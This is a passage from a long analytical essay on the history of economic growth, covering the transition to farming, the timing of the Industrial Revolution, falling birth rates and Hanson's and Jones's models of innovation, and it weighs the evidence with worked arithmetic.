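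A fivefold speed-up is far smaller than Hanson's 250-fold one, but the two are not directly comparable. Gignoux and colleagues compare farmers with foragers whose numbers were expanding, whereas Hanson compares farmers with the average over two million years. The choice of lineages also favours Gignoux and colleagues' conclusion, because lineages picked for seeming to have spread with farmers would be expected to expand after farming began.

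Hawks (2011), in *Growing genetic data suggest a two-phase model for prehistoric population expansions*, doubts the European result for another reason, which is that later migrations changed the mix of lineages so much that those now found in Europe may not show what happened to its foragers. Fu, Rudan and colleagues (2012), in *Complete Mitochondrial Genomes Reveal Neolithic Expansion into Europe*, partly address this problem by using ancient DNA to decide which lineages belonged to farmers.

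In *Global demographic history of human populations inferred from whole mitochondrial genomes*, Miller, Manica and Amos (2018) analysed more than 1,700 people from 20 populations and found no changes in population size that matched the start of farming. Most of the changes they found were much older. They do not rule out an effect from farming, because the archaeological evidence for larger populations is strong. In genetic data, migration and changes in how groups mixed can hide growth or look like it. The genetic evidence supports expansion before farming but is too inconsistent to show how much farming added to growth.

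### Why people took up farming

The first farmers seem to have gained little by switching from foraging. The economist Samuel Bowles argued this in a 2011 paper, *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, and *Spread of the cycles* reports that early farming often produced fewer calories for the effort than foraging. Farmers were also shorter and probably less healthy than the foragers before them.

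Climate helps explain when farming began. The last ice age gave way to warmer, more stable conditions about 12,000 years ago, and people then invented farming independently in at least seven places. After such a long period without farming, these inventions very likely had a common cause.

Matranga (2024), in *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, argues that larger differences between the seasons were the decisive cause of the shift to farming. Foragers who faced a long season of scarcity had reason to settle down and store food, which made it easier for them to take up farming. Using global climate data, he finds that people in places with stronger seasons were more likely to invent farming and quicker to adopt it from neighbours.

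Crowding may also have led people to farm. As the number of foragers in an area grows, each additional one brings in less food. Early farmers with spare land did not have this problem, so *Spread of the cycles* suggests that farming became worthwhile above a certain population density. Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) reports that the population of eastern North America nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept growing until shortly before people there domesticated plants. Downey and colleagues find little growth among Europe's foragers before farming arrived, but this is weak evidence against crowding as a cause of the original inventions, since farming came to Europe from elsewhere.

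Bowles and the economist Jung-Kyoo Choi emphasise property rights. Few people will plant a crop if their neighbours can take the harvest, so farming needed rules of ownership that many foraging groups lacked. Such rules are easier to enforce for fields and herds than for wild food scattered over a large area. The need for these rules could explain why people were slow to adopt farming even where the climate suited it.

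If crowding triggered farming, that supports Hanson's idea that a new growth mode begins when an economy reaches a certain size or density. If climate triggered it, the date farming began is little evidence of when an economy will produce the next mode on its own. Both could have contributed, with a better climate allowing populations to grow until farming became worthwhile.

### A transition of several thousand years

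People were already harvesting wild cereals in western Syria about 14,000 years ago, according to *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)*. *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition* describes the later move to domesticated crops as a series of small steps, each giving people slightly more control over their food. Lima and colleagues date the main population expansion in the Middle East to between about 12,000 and 8,000 years ago. In eastern North America, people domesticated plants only about 5,000 years ago.

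The change to farming took around 9,000 years, from the Syrian harvests to the North American crops. This is 4% of Hanson's doubling time for foragers, but about ten times his doubling time for farmers (author's arithmetic). The transition looks sharp on a graph of two million years, although nobody living through it would have noticed a break. Hanson's fitted curve, centred on 4856 BC with a CES power of 2.4, shows a sharper transition than the archaeological evidence does. It puts most of the change within about 2,400 years, while the expansion in the Middle East alone took about 4,000.

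## Whether the Industrial Revolution was sudden

The change to industry left much better records than the change to farming. England has accounts of wages, crops and livestock going back to the thirteenth century, so economists can look for the turning point in one country instead of inferring it from a few world totals. Since the 1980s, most of their revised estimates have made the Industrial Revolution look slower and the start of growth look earlier.

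### A smaller takeoff

In the traditional account, economic growth began with the Industrial Revolution around 1800. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published pioneering estimates of British output in 1962, but Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later found that growth during the Industrial Revolution had been slower than such estimates implied. Among other things, Crafts criticized Deane and Cole for assuming that people ate the same amount of grain throughout the eighteenth century, although incomes were rising and prices were changing.

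Slower growth during the Industrial Revolution implies that Britain was richer when it began, so some of the country's growth must have come before the factories. If income per person was 100 in 1850, it would have been 45 in 1770 if it had grown by 1% a year, and 67 if it had grown by 0.5% a year (author's arithmetic).

Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors looked for that earlier growth by estimating English output for every year back to 1270. They used the accounts of medieval manors, lists of dead farmers' possessions, and later farm accounts. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, starts the story in 1086 with the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of landed property. From then until 1270, the money value of output rose 8.2-fold, but population rose 2.55-fold and prices 3.21-fold, which together account for the whole increase. The rest of the record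 has several distinct phases:

| Period | Income per person | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 1270 to 1348 | Flat | – |
| 1348 to 1400 | Rises sharply | Falls steeply after the Black Death |
| 1400 to 1650 | Flat | Falls, then recovers from the late 1400s |
| 1650 to 1700 | Rises | Flat, then slightly down |
| 1700 to 1870 | Rises by 0.48% a year | Grows, very fast after 1800 |

Income per person grew by an average of 0.13% a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870. It slightly more than doubled in each period (author's arithmetic). Growth did speed up, but at 0.48% a year income rises only 33% over a sixty-year lifetime.

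Income per person grew slightly more slowly in the first half of the nineteenth century than it had after the Black Death or the English Civil War. In those earlier periods, a shrinking or stagnant population left more land and equipment for each worker, a source of growth that could not last. After 1800, incomes rose while the population was growing very fast. How sudden the Industrial Revolution was therefore depends on the measure. Hanson and Roodman use total output, which accelerated much more than income per person because it includes population growth.

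Broadberry also emphasises that Britain had fewer and milder periods of decline. Suppose an economy grows by 1% in six years out of ten and shrinks by 1% in the other four. Its average growth is 0.2% a year. If it grows in eight years and shrinks in only two, the average triples to 0.6%, even though growth in the good years is still 1% (author's arithmetic). Part of the acceleration may therefore have come from fewer and milder declines rather than faster invention.

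### Inferring productivity from wages and population

Income per person can rise because workers have more land or work more days, so it doesn't show when people became more productive. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate productivity separately for England from 1250 to 1870. In their simplest model, the daily wage is

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

where A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is the number of workers, and α measures how strongly wages fall as workers crowd onto the land.

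Bouscasse and colleagues estimate α from the Black Death, which reduced the number of workers without changing what people knew. They compare wages and population in the 1340s and the 1360s and get 0.70. They skip the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their old level. With this value, doubling the population lowers wages by 38% if productivity stays the same. If the population doubles and wages do not fall, productivity must have risen by 62% (author's arithmetic).

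Between 1300 and 1450, England's population halved and wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. Productivity had therefore barely changed in more than three centuries. During the seventeenth century, wages and population started to rise together, which is possible in this model only if productivity is rising.

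The estimated growth rates depend on how much detail the model includes:

| Model | Before 1600, per decade | 1600 to about 1800, per decade | After 1810, per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With land becoming less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last model. Before steam power, most energy came from people, animals and firewood, all of which needed land for food, fodder or forests. Coal removed much of this need. The exponent on land fell from 0.54 to 0.29 between 1760 and 1860, so a growing population depressed wages less, and in the model slower productivity growth is enough to explain why wages rose.

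The 5% is therefore a poor measure of how suddenly the economy changed. Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that one could also count the escape from dependence on land as productivity growth, as the simpler models do. Their method also cannot show whether there was a sudden break around 1810, because it assumes one. They did estimate when the earlier break came. The most likely date is 1600, but they put the chance that it came before 1640 at only 60%, and before 1680 at 73%.

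The estimate of zero productivity growth in England before 1600 is too imprecise to refute the continuous view. Kremer's world population figures imply that productivity grew by about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500, and rates from about −1% to 2% are compatible with the English data.

The economist James Robinson (2023), in *Discussion of “When did Growth Begin?”*, questions the method because it assumes that employers in medieval England competed for workers and paid them the value of what they produced. He calls this a very strong assumption. Bouscasse and colleagues reply that underpayment does not affect the results if workers always lost the same share of their pay. If employers gradually lost the power to underpay, the change would wrongly appear in the model as productivity growth, but Bouscasse and colleagues expect the error to be small because the change was probably slow.

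People may also have worked more days a year, so that the supply of labour grew faster than the population. *Unreal Wages?*, by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, estimates incomes from annual contracts and concludes that modern growth began more than two centuries earlier than commonly thought, because people worked more days a year. When Bouscasse and colleagues include these changes in working time, their estimate of productivity growth rises to 3% a decade after 1600 and 6% after 1810, but the date when growth begins stays the same.

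Other estimates also have two stages. Gregory Clark, whose wage data Bouscasse and colleagues use, puts the first change in the 1630s or 1640s, and Philippon finds breaks in British income around 1650 and 1830. The evidence for some growth well before the factories is fairly strong, but whether that early growth made the Industrial Revolution probable depends on what caused each stage.

### High wages and cheap coal

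Robert Allen argues that the Industrial Revolution happened in Britain because labour-saving machines were uniquely profitable there. A machine that costs 40 shillings a year and saves 60 days of work would pay for itself if workers earn a shilling a day, since it saves 60 shillings in wages, but would lose money if they earn half a shilling. Cheap coal makes a steam-powered machine even more profitable.

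This theory fits an early start to growth, because Allen attributes Britain's high wages in the eighteenth century to growth in the seventeenth. Coal's share of energy in England and Wales also rose over a long period, from about 11% in 1560 to half in 1700 and 92% in 1850 (author's arithmetic, using figures that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce from the historian E. A. Wrigley).

The evidence on wages is weaker for spinning, one of the most important industries. Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the thread*, find that women who spun thread by hand earned little even compared with other women, and that neither wages nor piece rates changed in a way that could explain the spinning jenny, one of the first machines to replace them. Allen had objected that their data included too many part-time and low-quality spinners, but they report the same result from a larger dataset. This is a serious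 problem for Allen's account of spinning, but it largely doesn't affect his argument about coal and steam.

If Allen is right, growth could jump again when labour is expensive and there is a cheap way to replace it. The size of the world economy would matter only indirectly, through its effect on prices, so past growth rates would be of little help in predicting the date or size of the next jump.

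### A culture of useful knowledge

Joel Mokyr instead emphasises what people knew. Before 1700, inventors could improve a technique by luck or patient trial and error, but they rarely understood why it worked, so progress soon slowed. *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (Mokyr 2017) gives water power as one example. Europeans had used it since the first century BC and improved it slowly for almost two thousand years. In the eighteenth century, engineers began to use careful experiments and mathematics, and improvements came much faster.

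On this theory, science and technology started to reinforce each other. Better theories helped people build better machines, which gave scientists new facts and instruments. Mokyr calls the Industrial Revolution in many ways a "phase transition", the same term Garfinkel uses for his alternative to continuous acceleration.

*Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick 2025) tests the theory on about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Book titles were then long enough to serve as short abstracts. Koschnick used a language model trained on historical text to measure how innovative each work was and how much it drew on other fields. In the early seventeenth century, technical works that drew on science, and scientific works that drew on technology, were either no more innovative than others in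 their field or less innovative. The relationship became positive around 1740.

Fields such as poetry, drama and travel writing show no similar change, and the result holds when a language model rewrites every title in a simpler style. A change in how people wrote titles is therefore less likely to explain the result. But the result is only a correlation between borrowed knowledge and innovation, and it does not show how much the economy gained.

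Mokyr's loop also probably does not explain all of England's growth, because productivity probably began to rise more than a century before 1740, too early for the loop to have started it. The loop may still have kept growth going and later made it faster. It does not explain every industry, however. The historian D. S. L. Cardwell observed that the great textile machines used no principles that would have puzzled Archimedes.

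A repeat would then require another change in how people discover and share knowledge. Larger populations and higher incomes alone would not be enough, since the world had growing populations and occasional inventions for thousands of years before the loop took hold.

### Institutions that protected growth

In the simplest model of Bouscasse and colleagues, productivity rose by 34% between 1600 and 1680, before the Glorious Revolution of 1688. It then grew by 4.5% a decade from 1680 to 1810, hardly faster than the 4.2% a decade of the previous forty years. Douglass North and Barry Weingast had traced growth to the revolution, after which Parliament and the courts limited the Crown's power and made property more secure.

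Robinson replies that 1688 was only one part of a long process. He points to the strengthening of the Tudor state in the 1530s, a law against monopolies in 1623 and the Petition of Right in 1628. He has also argued, with Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, that Atlantic trade enriched English merchants, who then demanded further reforms. Spain also traded across the Atlantic, but its political institutions were different at the start and did not develop in the same way.

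This reply preserves the theory but makes it harder to test, because if the relevant reforms began in the 1530s and continued past 1688, almost any start date for growth would fit. The account of Atlantic trade is more specific, but it describes a coincidence, in which the discovery of the Americas helped a country that already had suitable institutions. Such a coincidence gives no reason to expect a similar jump in growth when the world economy reaches some predictable size.

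### Population growth that made industry likely

A fourth group of theories builds on the feedback between population and technology, and in these theories something like an industrial revolution is almost unavoidable. In the model of Oded Galor and David Weil, parents eventually have fewer children and invest more in each one. Jones counts it among the models in which forces present from the beginning lead to industry without any outside push. A model by Robert Lucas instead requires an outside change that makes education and skills more rewarding.

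Jones's own model lies between them. In it, new ideas raise output per worker, while population growth lowers it by crowding the land. If land's share of output is one third, doubling the population lowers output per worker by about 21%, so technology must improve by more than 26% to outweigh the crowding. In his main simulation, twice as many researchers can eventually keep technology growing at the same rate from a level 2.8 times as high (author's arithmetic). That is far more than the improvement needed, and after thousands of years of near-stagnation, simulated incomes rise sharply at around the time they did historically.

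The result depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimate that, in modern times, the number of researchers must increase eightfold each time technology doubles, which implies that twice as many researchers support technology only 26% better. That is almost exactly the break-even point, at which Jones's model never produces an industrial revolution (author's arithmetic). Research may have been easier in the past, but an outcome that depends on a number so close to break-even is hard to call inevitable.

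Jones's simulation also needs help to match the population record. He adds changes in property rights, by which he means the share of output that goes to inventors. Between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century, the number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold, which he divides into three factors:

- 108 from a larger population;
- 4 from earlier discoveries that made research easier;
- 245 from better property rights.

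In Jones's model, the Industrial Revolution would have come more than 300 years later if property rights had stayed at their nineteenth-century level. He concludes that, for the parameters he considers, an industrial revolution was inevitable but its date was not. The factor of 245 is less reliable than it looks because Jones did not measure property rights. He chose values that made the model reproduce estimates of world population, so the values also reflect any errors in those estimates and any causes he left out.

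These theories offer the best support for the continuous view, but they do not necessarily predict another acceleration. In Jones's simulation, growth peaks and then falls towards zero as richer people have fewer children.

### Golden ages that ended

Long periods of growth have often not led to an industrial revolution. China prospered under the Song dynasty, and the Dutch Republic became one of Europe's richest countries in the seventeenth century, but neither had one of its own. Mokyr attributes their growth largely to trade, specialisation and better markets. Such gains shrink as people use up the best opportunities, and they are easy to destroy. Song China's wealth attracted invaders, including the Jurchen and the Mongols. Dutch growth ended in the eighteenth century because of war debts, hostile trade policies abroad and privileged groups at home.

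A purely institutional theory has trouble explaining the Dutch case, because Holland, like England, had institutions that favoured commerce. The Song case is hard to explain if a large population is enough to bring about industrialisation. Supporters of the continuous view can answer that both were temporary departures from a world trend, and that useful ideas survived elsewhere. That answer is reasonable, but it implies that a large, inventive economy can still be centuries away from industry.

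England before 1760 also looked much like these golden ages. *Smithian growth in Britain before the Industrial Revolution* measures specialisation from job titles and finds that the division of labour was more than two and a half times as advanced in 1800 as in the early sixteenth century. This is good evidence of a long build-up, but Mokyr expects growth from specialisation to run out.

Bouscasse and colleagues show how such growth could last for centuries without an escape from the Malthusian economy. In their model, wages eventually settle where population growth cancels out productivity growth:

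log of the long-run wage = μ / (α × γ) + a constant

Here μ is productivity growth per decade and γ is the response of population growth to income. They estimate that γ was very small, at 0.09 when they allow for changes in days worked, so England's population would have needed 116 years to recover half its losses from a plague. Given how important land was before industrialization, productivity growth of 3% a decade would eventually double wages, and 6% would quadruple them. Wages would stay at the new level while that growth continued and slowly fall back if it stopped.

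By 1860, land mattered much less, and the same growth of 6% a decade would eventually have raised wages 19-fold. An observer in 1700 could therefore have measured England's growth correctly without knowing whether it was a golden age or the start of something new. That depended on the later fall in the importance of land, which the earlier growth rate did not guarantee.

### A long build-up or a rare conjunction

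The continuous view is more plausible if the causes of industry had been accumulating for centuries and would sooner or later have produced it elsewhere. England's early growth, expanding coal industry and growing specialisation all fit this view. Industry looks more like a separate event if it required coal, useful science, Atlantic trade and suitable politics to occur together in one place. The golden ages that ended support this second view, because they show that growth and specialisation alone were not enough. On balance, the English record is better evidence of a long build-up to modest growth than of a build-up that was bound to end in industry.

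A gradual start does not favour Roodman over Hanson, because the English dates fit Hanson's fitted curve about as well as they fit a hyperbola. In Hanson's curve, the shift from farming to industry is so gradual that world growth reaches twice its farming-era rate around 1540, long before the first factories (author's arithmetic). The English dates are mainly evidence against the idea that growth was absent until about 1800 and then suddenly began.

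World data can easily make a gradual acceleration look sudden. In the population figures that Jones takes from Kremer, growth jumps from 0.11% a year in the seventeenth century to 0.39% in the eighteenth. A growth rate that rose smoothly, doubling about every 56 years, would produce the same jump between the two averages. World totals also hide changes in small countries. If annual growth rises by half a percentage point in a country with 2% of world output, world growth rises by only 0.01 points (author's arithmetic). The acceleration then appears in world data only when larger economies follow, which may be long after it began. World data can also make abrupt changes look gradual, because changes in many countries at different dates can add up to a smooth curve.

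## Whether falling birth rates stopped the acceleration

Whether industry arrived slowly or suddenly, world growth sped up for at least two centuries and then stopped speeding up. The best-known explanation is that richer people began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more inventors. This is probably partly right, but it doesn't fit some of the dates well.

### From five children to two

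In the demographic transition, death rates fall before birth rates do. Suppose a country has 40 births and 38 deaths a year per 1,000 people, so its population grows by 0.2% a year. If better food and medicine cut deaths to 15, growth jumps to 2.5%, and it stops only when births also fall to 15. *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus* (2025) notes that each society has had this burst of growth only once. Malthus wrote during the early phase of Britain's burst and mistook it for a general rule.

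For the world as a whole, the burst peaked in the 1960s. Golosovsky (2010), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth*, dates the peak to 1962, when about 3 billion people were alive and their number was growing by 2.1% a year. Roodman has the same peak rate in 1968. Women were then having about as many children as in the early 1950s, but the number has more than halved since:

| Date | Births per woman, worldwide |
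|---|---|
| 1950 to 1955 | about 5 |
| 1963 | 5.3 |
| 1990 | 3.3 |
| 2015 to 2020 | about 2.5 |
| 2026 | 2.23 |

The five-year averages are United Nations estimates from a graph in Jones (2022), *The End of Economic Growth?*. The 1963 figure comes from James (2026), *In 1963, the average woman on had about 5.3 children*, and the 1990 figure from the research institute IISD. The latest UN figure, for 2026, appears in Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*.

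That article reports a new study by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think the true figure for 2026 is at most 2.19 births per woman. They estimate that the world needs 2.20 to keep its population constant, so births may already be too few, though they admit the difference is within the margin of error. Population would keep growing for a while because the large generations born decades ago are now having children. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect it to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN expects a peak of 10.29 billion in 2084. The UN has repeatedly lowered its projections, which is a reason to take the earlier date seriously. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, compared with about 30% a decade earlier.

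### Alexander's cancelled singularity

The blogger Scott Alexander popularised the link between birth rates and growth in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). He plots the doubling time of the world economy against the number of years before 2020. For most of history, the points fall roughly along a straight line that would reach a doubling time of zero early in the twenty-first century. Around 1960, doubling times stop getting shorter.

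Alexander argues that more money used to mean more food, more people and therefore more researchers. With industrialization, people could instead spend the money on machines that did the work of extra people. But "tractors can't invent things", so the feedback from money to researchers weakened. By his account, Britain had left the accelerating path by about 1900 and the whole world by about 1960.

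He calls the essay very speculative, and his graph exaggerates the break. Its horizontal axis shows years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, so the period from 1960 to 2010 covers a sixfold range, from 60 to 10. If he had counted back from 2100, the same period would run from 140 to 90, and the plateau would take up far less of the graph.

Alexander also points out that population growth has a biological limit. Because of this limit, population could not have stayed on a hyperbola for long even if parents had kept wanting large families. The doomsday equation requires growth of 2.5% a year by 1987, which is as fast as DeLong's well-fed settlers managed. By 2007 it requires 5%, or about eight surviving children per woman if mothers are 28 on average (author's arithmetic). Smaller families ended the acceleration of population a few decades before biology would have.

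### Fewer children with more schooling

Economists have formal models of why parents would choose smaller families as they get richer. Jones lists several that give education a central role, including the one by Oded Galor and David Weil. In their model, parents care about how many children they have and how much those children will be able to earn. Each child takes up a share of the parents' time, τ, for basic care, and a further share, e, for education. Parents who are comfortably above subsistence spend a fixed share of their time, γ, on children, so

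number of children = γ / (τ + e)

Suppose γ is 30% and τ is 5%. Parents who provide no education have six children. If they spend another 10% of their time educating each child, they have two. Very poor parents behave differently, because they must first work enough to feed themselves. When their income rises, they have more time for children and so have more of them, as in the Malthusian model.

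In the model, faster technological change makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate each one more. Better-educated children then improve technology further, so income per person can keep growing after population growth slows. A fall in births also need not reduce the supply of inventors, since two educated children may produce more inventions than six who cannot read.

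### What smaller families can explain

The dates are a problem for the simplest version of the claim that falling birth rates stopped the acceleration. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, but world population growth kept rising until the 1960s. World population more than doubled between 1870 and 1960. If the rate of technological progress had risen in proportion to population, growth in the leading economies should have risen from 2% to more than 4% a year.

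Falling birth rates fit the timing of the slowdown better if the birth rates that matter are those of the richest countries. Davidson estimates that the feedback from output to population growth broke there around 1880, close to when steady growth began. But the number of researchers kept rising long afterwards. US research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, so growth would have sped up despite smaller families if new ideas had not become harder to find.

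The two causes probably worked together. Harder research meant that the number of researchers had to keep growing just to keep growth constant, and the demographic transition meant that a richer economy no longer supplied them automatically. Without that transition, the feedback might even have grown stronger after industrialization. Combining Kremer's Malthusian model with the estimate by Bloom and colleagues of how fast research gets harder gives

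scale exponent = 1 − 3 × land's share of output

This is zero when land's share is a third, so growth would not accelerate. With a land share of 10%, it is 0.7 (author's arithmetic). The broken link mattered most in an economy that depended little on land, until population growth reached its biological limit.

A rough calculation shows how much the slowdown in population growth has cost so far. Roodman's curve implies that world output should have grown by 5.9% a year between 2000 and 2019, but it grew by 3.7%. Suppose population had instead kept growing at its peak rate of 2.1% a year after 1968. By 2010 the world would have had about 8.4 billion people instead of 6.9 billion. With about a fifth more potential inventors, growth in income per person might have been up to a fifth faster (author's arithmetic):

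| World output, 2000 to 2019 | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Gap between Roodman's curve and actual growth | 2.2 |
| Explained by slower population growth | 0.9 |
| Explained by fewer inventors | at most 0.5 |
| Unexplained | at least 0.8 |

Smaller families can therefore explain at most about two thirds of the gap. The estimate for inventors is on the high side, because most of the people missing because of lower birth rates would have been born in poor countries, where few could have become researchers.

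A model that Golosovsky reviews, by Andrey Korotayev and colleagues, has a similar gap. In it,

growth of population = r × S × (1 − l)

growth of S = c × population

where S is income per person above subsistence, l is the share of people who can read, and r and c are constants. As incomes rise, more people learn to read and have fewer children. Once everyone can read, population stops growing and S keeps growing at a constant rate. But Golosovsky finds that the actual growth of S peaked at about 4% a year in the 1960s and then fell. Literacy in this model can explain why growth stopped accelerating, but not why it slowed down.

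Golosovsky suspects that a "phase transition" affected the whole of society at once in the 1960s, and he notes that the share of Europeans living in what became the European Union also jumped around then. That jump is weak evidence, because governments decided when their countries joined. A simpler explanation is that post-war rebuilding in Europe and Japan raised growth for a time and then ended.

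### A population peak in 2030

Yakovenko proposes a different reason for the end of hyperbolic growth. He plots 1 divided by population, because a hyperbola then becomes a falling straight line that reaches zero on the date when population would be infinite. From about 1800 to 2000, the data lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030. After 2000, they bend above it.

To match the bend, he changes the formula to

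N = C / √((2030 − t)² + τ²)

where t is the year, C is 263 billion and τ is 32 years. Long before 2030, τ makes little difference and the curve is almost a hyperbola. In 2030 the first term under the root is zero, so population peaks at C/τ. His fitted figure is 8.23 billion. Yakovenko thinks the human lifespan sets the limit, because growth cannot keep accelerating once society changes greatly within a single lifetime.

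The formula matches population size since 1700 well, but it gets the timing of the slowdown wrong. It has growth peaking at 1.6% a year in 1998, about thirty years too late, and gives only 1.2% for 1965, when the actual rate was about 2% (author's arithmetic). The UN's estimate for July 2026, 8.3 billion, is already above the formula's predicted population peak, although Yakovenko uses World Bank figures, which are slightly lower.

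Yakovenko's forecast for the years after 2030 is even less plausible. He has population falling as quickly as it rose, to 5.82 billion in 2062, so deaths would have to exceed births by about 75 million a year on average. The UN expects 132.5 million births in 2026. Even if births soon fell by half, about 140 million people would have to die each year (author's arithmetic). He grants that the peak could come a decade or two later, but the steep fall comes from the symmetry of his formula and has no demographic basis.

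### Jones's empty planet

A slower decline could still have large effects on growth. Most models of growth through ideas assume a constant or growing population, and Jones asks what happens if it shrinks. In his simplest version, as in Kremer's model, a given number of people always improves technology by the same percentage. If population falls by a fraction η every year, the total number of person-years still to come is

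today's population / η

With a decline of 1% a year, all future generations together have only as many years in which to invent things as today's population would have in a century. If ideas now raise income by a fraction g each year, income per person approaches

today's income × e^(g/η)

When g and η are both 1%, growth fades out after making people about 2.7 times as rich as today. If ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimate, final income is only 1.6 to 1.9 times today's. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, in which living standards stagnate as the population gradually dies out.

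A small but constant population does not have this effect. Income would keep rising without limit, though more and more slowly if ideas got harder to find. The result therefore depends on the population shrinking indefinitely, and nobody can know whether it will. Asia Times describes a second fall in fertility over the past decade, which took even France and Sweden well below replacement. But Jones mentions that groups with large families could come to make up more of the population. One example is Israel's ultraorthodox Jews, who have recently had more than seven children per woman.

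The world could also make better use of the people it has. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* mentions the many talented people in China and India, and the many women, who never had the chance to become researchers. Doubling the share of people who do research would offset a population decline of 1% a year for about 70 years (author's arithmetic). Jones also finds that if a society waits too long to adopt the best fertility policies, even those policies can no longer prevent the empty planet.

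### Hanson's innovation pause

Hanson applies similar reasoning to growth modes. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, he argues that within a mode, people use up the easiest innovations first, but a richer world finds further ones more easily, and these two effects roughly cancel out. So the number of innovations each year depends on the size of the economy. If the economy shrinks to a tenth of its peak, innovation falls to a tenth or less and recovers only once the economy has grown back.

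A reader objected that innovation would slow but not stop, since the remaining people would still invent things. Hanson replied that they would add less each year to what people had already discovered. Both are right, because yearly additions can continue forever and still have a finite total if they shrink fast enough.

Hanson estimates that total in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, in which he expects population to peak about 30 years after roughly 2023. He compares an economy that halves every H years with one that keeps doubling every D years, and asks how long the growing one would need to produce as much as the shrinking one ever will. The answer is

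T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

With a D of 23.9 years, and including the 30 years before the peak, he gets:

| Births per woman | Halving time | Innovation left, in years of normal growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 92 |

After that, he expects a pause that could last centuries, unless cheap human-level AI has replaced the missing people by then. He thought meeting that deadline would be "quite a challenge", but AI has advanced a great deal since he wrote this.

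The estimate depends heavily on when the decline begins. If population peaks in 2084, as the UN expects, Hanson's middle case allows as much total innovation as normal growth would produce by about 2127, rather than by 2097 (author's arithmetic). His assumption that innovation follows the size of the economy is also doubtful. Another reader thought better institutions could produce more innovation from far fewer people. Hanson anticipated this objection, arguing that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation without much success. However, the number of researchers has grown much faster than the population for decades.

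The pause matters for Hanson's older forecast because a new growth mode may need an economy of a certain size. His dates of 2067, 2072 and 2075 for the next mode fall before innovation runs out in his middle case, but 2120 does not. If the economy peaked just short of the necessary size, the next chance might not come for centuries.

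## Acceleration in energy use, social development and natural history

Estimates of output before 1800 are barely independent of population estimates, because scholars calculated early output from population. Measures based on other evidence could show whether the acceleration was real. Historians have tried energy use and city size, and some writers go back much further, to the growth of animal brains and major events in natural history.

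### Morris's index

The Stanford historian Ian Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, wanted to explain why the West came to dominate the world. He scored the most advanced societies of East and West at intervals from 14,000 BC to AD 2000. By social development he means a group's ability to master its surroundings and get things done. His index has four parts:

- energy capture, which is all the energy a person uses in a day as food, fuel and raw materials;
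- organization, for which he uses the size of the largest city;
- war-making capacity;
- information technology.

On each part, the region that led in 2000 gets 250 points and every other society gets points in proportion. Americans used 230,000 kilocalories per person per day, so the West scores 250 for energy. Japan used 104,000, which gives the East 113.

Energy capture matters most for earlier periods. Adults need at least 2,000 kilocalories of food a day. Morris estimates that foragers in 14,000 BC used about 4,000 in total, including fuel, clothing and shelter. Romans in Italy used about 31,000 in the first century AD, and northwest Europeans did not pass that level until the seventeenth century. The table shows how fast energy capture and the total score grew in the West (author's arithmetic):

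| Period | Energy per person, growth per year | Total score, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 10,000 BC | 0.006% | 0.006% |
| 10,000 to 3000 BC | 0.013% | 0.013% |
| 3000 BC to AD 1 | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| AD 1 to 1700 | 0.002% | −0.003% |
| 1700 to 1800 | 0.17% | 0.21% |
| 1800 to 1900 | 0.88% | 1.2% |
| 1900 to 2000 | 0.92% | 1.7% |

The industrial acceleration is clear. The total score grew about 30 times as fast in the nineteenth century as in the three millennia before Christ, and no plausible error in the ancient figures could account for a difference that large.

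The shift to farming is harder to see, because growth in energy use per person was already fast by earlier standards at the end of the ice age and only doubled after 10,000 BC. Morris estimates that the early human species *Homo habilis*, which lived about two million years ago, used 1,500 kilocalories per person. From then until 14,000 BC, energy use grew by about 0.00005% a year. Growth was over 100 times faster during the next 4,000 years, when everyone was still a forager, and about 250 times faster between 10,000 and 3000 BC (author's arithmetic). The last figure matches Hanson's speed-up for farming only by coincidence, since he measures total output and these figures are per person. The timing is more informative, because it again suggests that growth sped up before farming began.

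Morris sees modern growth as an extreme example of growth that had been under way for thousands of years and had tended to accelerate. His figures fit this view well up to AD 1, but energy use per person then hardly changed for 1,700 years. He attributes the pause to a ceiling of slightly more than 30,000 kilocalories for societies that got nearly all their energy from plants and animals. Rome and Song dynasty China both reached it. Growth resumed strongly only when people learned to turn the heat of burning coal into motion.

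This kind of ceiling supports Garfinkel's suggestion that some barrier held growth back until industry removed it. It is weaker evidence against continuous growth in total output. World population more than tripled between AD 1 and 1700, so total energy use kept rising even though use per person stayed about the same.

### Guesses between two fixed points

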